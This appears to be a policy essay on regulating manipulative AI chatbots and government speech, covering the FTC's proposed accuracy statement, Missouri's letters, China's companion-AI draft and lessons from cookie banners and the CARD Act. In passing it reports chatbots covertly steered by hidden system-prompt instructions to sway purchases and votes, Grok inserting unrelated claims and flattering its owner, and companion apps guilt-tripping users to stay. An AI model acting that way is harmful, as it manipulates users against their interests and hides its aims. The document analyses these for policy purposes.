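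Helen Norton, who defines manipulation as covert influence to the speaker's advantage, thinks this doctrine addresses only part of the problem. In *The Government's Speech and the Constitution* (2019), she accepts that private speakers cannot demand to be included in the government's message, but argues that the message itself can violate people's rights, depending on its effects and the government's purpose. An official's lie can take away someone's liberty as effectively as force. If police officers falsely claim to have a search warrant, a resident's agreement to let them in is not valid consent. A benefits agency whose chatbot misled applicants about their right to appeal would be doing something similar.

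Under this approach, ordinary political spin would rarely violate the Constitution, so voters, journalists and legislators would have to deal with most of it. They can do that only if they know when the government is speaking. Norton and Danielle Citron therefore argued in *Government Speech 2.0* (2010) that the government should be able to rely on the doctrine only when it makes clear that a message is its own. State-scripted articles that resurface in a chatbot's answer would fail that test.

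Congress has imposed a similar requirement by regularly forbidding agencies to spend money on unauthorised propaganda. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Education Department broke this rule when it paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to promote its education law without ensuring that he disclosed the payment. The wrong is almost the same as in the publisher's hidden payment to the bookshop.

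Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, argues that American law protects listeners from the state's power but leaves them exposed to dominant technology companies. She is right about laws that censor or compel private speech, but the contrast is weaker when the government itself is speaking. Dawood cites Norton's point that the law can already forbid falsehoods and require disclosures when a seller knows more than its customers. People have fewer such protections when they listen to their government.

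### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

There is strong evidence that governments can punish more severely than companies and can remove alternatives that competition would otherwise provide. There is also strong evidence that a company can change what people buy with a few lines of instructions to an AI model. This evidence cannot establish which danger is worse overall, because there is no common measure for the harm of buying an extra sponsored book and the harm of not getting an answer about a dissident.

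It also cannot show how likely a democratic government is to turn a rule about sales tactics into political control. Opponents of regulation often reason from the worst case. Dawood describes the law professor Vincent Blasi's "pathological perspective", on which courts should design free speech law "for the worst of times". That is a good reason for caution, since a constitution has to work under bad governments too, but how much caution depends on how likely the worst case is.

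A rough calculation shows how much. The European Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year. Suppose that the law also added some yearly chance of serious political abuse. It would break even when

added yearly chance of abuse × cost of the abuse = €13.7 billion.

| Added yearly chance of serious abuse | Cost of abuse at which the law breaks even |
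|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | €137 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | €13.7 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | €1,370 trillion |

The middle figure is about three-quarters of the EU's annual GDP. People will probably oppose the law if they think the chance is one in ten and support it if they think it is one in 100,000. No existing study shows that either estimate is wrong, and money is a poor measure of the harm done by a stolen election.

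The chance of abuse also depends on the rule. A ban on false claims about how many items are left in stock is much harder to abuse than a power to decide which AI answers are ideologically neutral.

Private manipulation also has a worst case, in which the owner of a dominant chatbot tries to swing an election. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a covert instruction shifted at most about 1% of the votes. But some elections are closer than that, and an owner might use less restrained methods than the researchers did.

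In a country without independent courts, even a sensible consumer rule is riskier, because the agency that enforces it may also enforce censorship. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 campaign in which China's internet regulator made companies improve their filters. The regulator reported that the filters now blocked both pornography and politically sensitive content more accurately.

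## Whether regulators can reduce manipulation without adding to it

A rule against manipulative chatbots helps only if the officials who apply it make better judgments than the customers it protects. Officials also make mistakes, and some have political aims. Economists debated this problem long before chatbots existed, and officials in Washington, Missouri and China have provided real examples since 2025.

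### Why officials might do worse than customers

In *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), the economist Edward Glaeser accepts that people make predictable errors and that sellers exploit them, but he doubts that this favours regulation, because officials make errors too. In his account, people make more errors when sellers gain more from persuading them or can do it more cheaply, and fewer when they have more reason to find out the truth.

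A customer who buys the wrong book loses $30, so she has more reason to be careful than an official who writes a bad rule about bookselling and loses nothing. Voters also have little reason to study the rule, since a single vote almost never decides an election. And an industry that wants to spread a convenient belief can spend less persuading a handful of officials than persuading millions of customers. Glaeser concludes that human error often strengthens the case for limited government.

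AI weakens the part of his argument about cost. In the book-shopping experiment, a few lines in a system prompt changed the choices of about a third of customers, and the same lines would work on another million customers at little extra cost. Persuading customers may now cost less than lobbying a regulator.

Customers also can't correct for bias they have no evidence of, however careful they are. Fewer than a quarter of those who used the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias. An official may care less than the customer about the $30, but he can demand the system prompt and the publisher's contract. Officials should therefore judge better when the answer is in a company's records, and customers when the question is what they like. That favours rules about secret payments over rules about how friendly a chatbot may be.

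In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), Ronald Coase, another economist, observed that intellectuals wanted the government to regulate goods but not ideas. He saw no reason to expect the same government to be competent in the first market and dangerous in the second, and suspected that intellectuals exempted ideas because ideas were their own trade. He added that if customers' ignorance justifies regulation, ideas need it more, since most people find it harder to judge economic policies than food. Coase wanted one standard for both markets, not censorship, and that standard could just as well mean less regulation of goods.

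A chatbot can operate in both the market for goods and the market for ideas, sometimes in one conversation. It can recommend a history of Rome and then explain who was responsible for the fall of the Roman Republic. There are two fairly good answers to Coase's argument for treating the two markets alike, and both support letting a regulator police the recommendation but not the explanation. A government has much more to gain from what voters believe than from how a book sells. Claims about products are also easier to check, since an investigator can count the copies in a warehouse but has no comparable way to settle a historical argument.

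### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a national policy on AI. The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs". The agency published *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on 1 July, almost four months late, and accepted public comments until the end of the month. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal.

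According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have promised the public, openly or by implication, that their systems will pursue the aims users set. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other aim may therefore deceive its users. One of the FTC's examples is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it considers "historical injustices". Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because the technology is imperfect, don't count as this kind of deception, but a company may not mislead people about how often they happen.

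A company could keep its design if it disclosed the design's aim. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

The FTC also claims that its theory can displace state law. The FTC (2026) complained that Colorado's AI Act appears to make companies alter their models' output to advance "the state's ideological objectives". Colorado had replaced that law by then. The new version covers AI that influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

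Suppose a developer worries that its loan-scoring model turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, and adjusts the model without telling the bank. The FTC thinks the developer may have deceived the bank, and that wanting to comply with Colorado's law would be no defence. It also says that federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Rozen and Godoy report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026) that the same reasoning could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

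### What the critics say

The FTC received more than 300 comments. Most were critical, including several from conservative and free-market groups, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*.

Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, object in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that there is no unaltered, neutral model for developers to return to. A model is not much use after only its first stage of training, so developers have to teach it which answers to prefer, and that always involves judgement. A particular fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups think calling a whole language model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. They ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers to drop their hidden ideological aims or print a prominent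 warning about them. A later administration could use the same power against answers about vaccines or the climate.

The groups also accuse the government of caring about only one side's ideology. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok for a time brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and at another time praised Musk extravagantly. The groups blame changes at his company and know of no FTC investigation. CyberScoop found more than half a dozen mentions of Anthropic in the statement's footnotes, many as examples of bias. Grok appears once, in a line from its own advertising. This omission is damaging because Grok fits the FTC's theory better than most of the examples the agency chose.

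*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) compares the proposal with a 2004 request from activists that the FTC investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman declined because he could not have judged the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues think "truth-seeking" and "helpful" are slogans of the same kind. Lawyers call such claims puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as fact.

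They contrast this with a case about a book that promised to reverse diabetes. A federal court would not rule on the book's medical theory, but it let the FTC challenge two advertising claims. One was that the method had nothing to do with diet, although part of it did. The other was that science had proved the method, although the publisher had no evidence of any test. A court could check both claims without deciding how to treat diabetes.

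The FTC's evidence about what users expect is also weak. The agency relies on Anthropic's finding that only 8.7% of users check important facts in their conversations with its chatbot, and infers that the rest trust the system to serve their aims. Szóka and colleagues reply that those people may simply be busy or lazy.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) shares the FTC's dislike of a patchwork of state laws, which makes its criticism harder to dismiss as partisan. ICLE looked at the terms of six AI providers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found that all of them warn users about inaccurate answers. It also knows of no state AI law that would force a company to break the federal ban on deception. Colorado's new law doesn't seem to, because a developer could adjust its loan model and tell the bank it had done so. The digital rights groups add that a policy statement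 is only an agency's opinion and can't override a state law by itself.

### The case for the statement

Szóka and colleagues accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends a product because of a hidden financial interest. A defender of the FTC can ask why a hidden political interest should be different, since in either case the user asks for an honest answer and gets one shaped by an aim she doesn't know about. This is Coase's argument again, and people who want the law to punish secret sponsorship need to answer it.

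Users also find it hard to detect the influence themselves. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a partly supportive comment from a national security think tank, says consumers have no practical way to check the data behind a model. FDD worries most about foreign propaganda and wants the FTC to treat undisclosed reliance on hostile state media as a possible deception. Szóka and colleagues suggest that users compare several chatbots, but comparison works badly if all the chatbots were trained on the same state-scripted articles.

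The remedy is also fairly mild, since a company may hold any opinion as long as it discloses it. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it is policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect.

This defence works for a narrow kind of case. If a company advertised a chatbot as free of its owner's influence but secretly instructed it to praise him, an investigator could prove the deception by comparing the prompt with the advertisement, without deciding whether he deserved the praise. But the FTC went beyond specific promises and hidden instructions. It would itself draw the line between bias and acceptable design, which it concedes in a footnote "may be difficult to draw".

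The proposal could also cause the kind of manipulation it condemns. A company that fears an investigation can quietly change what its chatbot says about race or sex, giving answers it expects the FTC to like. It would then be steering users towards an aim chosen by the government rather than by them. The company would be reluctant to disclose this, because it would be accusing its own regulator. The Cato Institute sees a similar danger in the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News about its selection of stories. Warnings and draft statements can have this effect without becoming law.

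### Missouri's letters

Missouri's attorney general tried a similar theory a year before the FTC. A conservative website had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. In July 2025, the attorney general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta to demand internal records about how they shaped such answers. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone. FIRE called the letter to OpenAI jawboning.

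The website had asked for an opinion, so the attorney general had no correct ranking to compare the answers with. He also identified no customer who had lost money. No lawsuit appears to have followed, but the letters could still do harm. The easiest way for a company to avoid another letter is to make its chatbot refuse questions about presidents, and users would never learn why it refused.

The state lawsuits over sycophancy rely on the same kind of law as the Missouri letters. But the states suing OpenAI must prove in court that the company misled people about its product or harmed them, while the letters could have an effect without any proof.

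### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users. Much of the draft would appeal to supporters of the New York and Washington laws. It would bar providers from using emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health or setting "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Providers could not design products to replace human company or create dependence. Companions would have to let users leave easily and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The rule on leaving seems to cover the pleas and teasers that De Freitas and colleagues found on five of the six companion apps they tested.

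The draft combines these protections with political censorship. The article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that endangers national security, harms the nation's honour or spreads rumours that disturb the economic and social order. Another article requires training data to reflect "core socialist values". Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users need a security assessment, so the same regulator can examine both how a companion ends conversations and what it says about the government.

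This does not mean that a ban on guilt-tripping leads to censorship, because China already had similar political rules for chatbots in 2023, before it wrote any for companion chatbots. The danger comes from having one agency enforce both kinds of rules. A company that depends on that agency's approval for everything can't easily resist a political request by pointing out that its product treats lonely people well.

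### Earlier attempts to correct sellers

**Cookie banners.** Since 2009, EU law has required websites to get a visitor's consent before storing most tracking files, called cookies, on her device. Lawmakers wanted to give people a choice, but they let each website design the screen that offered it, which gave companies a new place to manipulate visitors. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined the consent screens that popular British websites bought from the five leading suppliers. Only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers derived from European law. In their small experiment, removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

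A narrower demand worked better. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google added a "Reject all" button in Europe within months. The violation was hard to dispute because anyone could count the clicks.

In 1978, the FTC's staff proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand its purpose and limiting advertisements for sugary food aimed at older children. The *Washington Post* warned that the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny" (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026). Broadcasters and food companies lobbied hard against it, and in 1980 Congress took away the agency's power to restrict children's advertising as unfair. The FTC dropped the plan in 1981.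 Its staff still considered the concern about young children legitimate but saw no workable remedy, because small children watched many of the same programmes as everyone else. A ban would either miss most of the advertisements children saw or remove advertisements from adults' screens too.

Consistent with Glaeser's theory, industry found it practical to persuade a few hundred officials and legislators, but unexpectedly, it persuaded them to regulate less. His argument is therefore a reason to expect bad decisions from government, which may include leaving a real problem alone. Quebec went ahead with a ban at about the same time. Dhar and Baylis (2011) compared households that the ban should have affected with those it should not have, and estimated that the ban made families 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week.

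The clearest success is the Credit CARD Act, a 2009 American law that limited several fees customers tended to overlook, including the charge for going over a credit limit. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal and colleagues used data on 160 million card accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. They estimated that the fee limits saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, and found no sign that card companies responded by raising interest rates or lending less.

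The same law required each bill to show how much interest people would save by paying off their debt within three years. Slightly more people then made the suggested payment, but the researchers detected no change in how much people repaid overall.

American banks preserved overdraft fees by coaxing customers to opt in. The CARD Act also required customers to opt in before they could be charged for exceeding a credit limit, but it limited the fee too, so card companies had much less reason to coax anyone. That suggests that removing the profit from a practice works better than regulating what companies say about it. A ban on secret payments to an AI assistant would follow this pattern. Rules about what a chatbot says, however, will block some useful information, which a limit on a fee does not.

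### When a rule is worth the risk

Suppose manipulation by shopping assistants does 100 units of harm a year. A proposed rule would remove 30% of it, a gain of 30. It would also cost 10 in lost useful speech, for example because cautious shops stop their assistants from mentioning real shortages. That leaves a net gain of 20, before counting the risk that officials misuse the rule. The rule is worth having only if

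chance of misuse × cost of misuse < harm removed − useful speech lost.

The expected damage from misuse must therefore stay below 20. If misuse would cause damage of 400, its probability in any year must be below 5%, because 5% of 400 is 20. Changing one assumption at a time moves that limit a lot.

| Assumption changed | Net gain before misuse | Cost of misuse | Misuse must be less likely than |
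|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Rule removes 15% of the harm | 5 | 400 | 1.25% |
| Rule removes 10% of the harm | 0 | 400 | No chance is low enough |
| Lost speech costs 20 | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Courts stop misuse early | 20 | 100 | 20% |

Supporters of regulation often discuss how bad manipulation is, and opponents how bad censorship would be, but these invented numbers show that it also matters whether a rule works. If the rule removes only a tenth of the harm in this example, the lost speech cancels out the whole benefit, and even an honest regulator can't make the rule worthwhile. Google DeepMind's experiments are a reason for caution, because cutting manipulative tactics in policy conversations made no significant difference to how often people changed their views.

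Lost speech is easy to underestimate because nobody sees what a company deleted. ICLE cites a 1989 FTC study in which the economists Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios examined the breakfast cereal market after producers began to advertise a link between fibre and a lower risk of cancer. Regulators had previously discouraged such claims. People ate more high-fibre cereal once they heard them, so the earlier caution had apparently kept useful information from shoppers.

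There is a good case for banning invented shortages, because such a ban is hard to abuse and restricts little useful speech if it covers only false claims. The FTC's accuracy statement is hard to justify, because the agency has not measured any harm it would remove and critics fear it could be misused for political control over answers that many millions of people read.

### Which safeguard prevents which failure

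A narrow list of forbidden tactics limits officials' discretion. If the law lets an authority ask only whether a stock count was false, the authority can't use it against a ranking of presidents. The list protects people only while officials can't lengthen it at will. That is a reason to watch the European Commission's proposed power to add, on its own, deceptive designs to the Digital Fairness Act. The drawback of a narrow list is that unlisted tactics may stay legal.

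To guard against partisan rules, a statute could require viewpoint neutrality by forbidding officials to consider the opinion in an answer when they decide whether a company broke the law. One test of a rule is whether the same official would still act if the politics were reversed. Missouri's attorney general, for example, would have had to write the same letters if the chatbots had put Joe Biden last. But officials can still enforce a neutrally worded rule against opponents and ignore it for friends, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suspect when they compare the government's treatment of Grok and Anthropic. They also argue that even a neutral accuracy standard would be unconstitutional, because it would stop people from building a chatbot with a point of view.

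The FTC is designed to resist orders from politicians. It has five seats, no more than three of which can go to one party, and commissioners serve seven-year terms. But Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the commission voted 2–0 to publish the accuracy statement he had ordered. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) told the FTC that the statement undermines the agency's credibility as an independent body.

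Political pressure can also make an agency do less. In 2024, the FTC reached a settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* reports that the FTC later set the settlement aside, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation and conflicted with the president's AI policy. Fake reviews are much closer to ordinary commercial manipulation than a chatbot's views on equity are. If state attorneys general can also enforce the law, no single appointee can abandon it, but more officials can send letters like Missouri's.

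Courts can stop an agency that exceeds its powers, but this can take years. The digital rights groups recall that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005. In 2008, after a complaint that Public Knowledge had helped bring, it tried to enforce those principles against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010.

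Court review also depends on someone being willing to sue. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles. The commission could not ban the books, but distributors withdrew them anyway. Publishers sued in that case, but an AI company that wants government contracts may prefer to change a few of its product's answers. Courts also rarely order an agency to prosecute, so they can do little when officials choose not to enforce the rules against a company they favor.

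Published enforcement data can expose that kind of favouritism. An agency could be required to publish every complaint it receives about AI companies, every letter it sends them and every case it drops, with reasons. Journalists could then see whether it pursued one company for using hidden instructions and ignored another that did the same. Letters would lose some of their force if companies knew the letters would be public.

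Data would also help show whether a rule works. Agarwal and colleagues were able to measure the effect of the CARD Act because banks already reported account information to a federal regulator. AI companies could likewise give approved researchers samples of conversations from before and after a rule took effect, with users' identities removed. Without data like this, nobody will know how much of the harm a rule has removed.

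An expiry date makes it less likely that a failed rule will stay in force. Europeans have clicked on cookie banners for well over a decade, partly because repealing or fixing a law takes a new majority. If a rule lapses unless legislators renew it, its supporters have to show that it worked. An expiry date also limits the damage from misuse. If misuse does the same amount of harm each year, a rule that lapses after four years does 60% less harm than one that lasts for ten.

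A temporary rule has to last long enough to have an effect. A company facing a two-year rule might delay expensive changes and hope the legislature lets the rule lapse. The FTC's case against Amazon took 27 months to settle, so a two-year rule could expire before its first important case was over.
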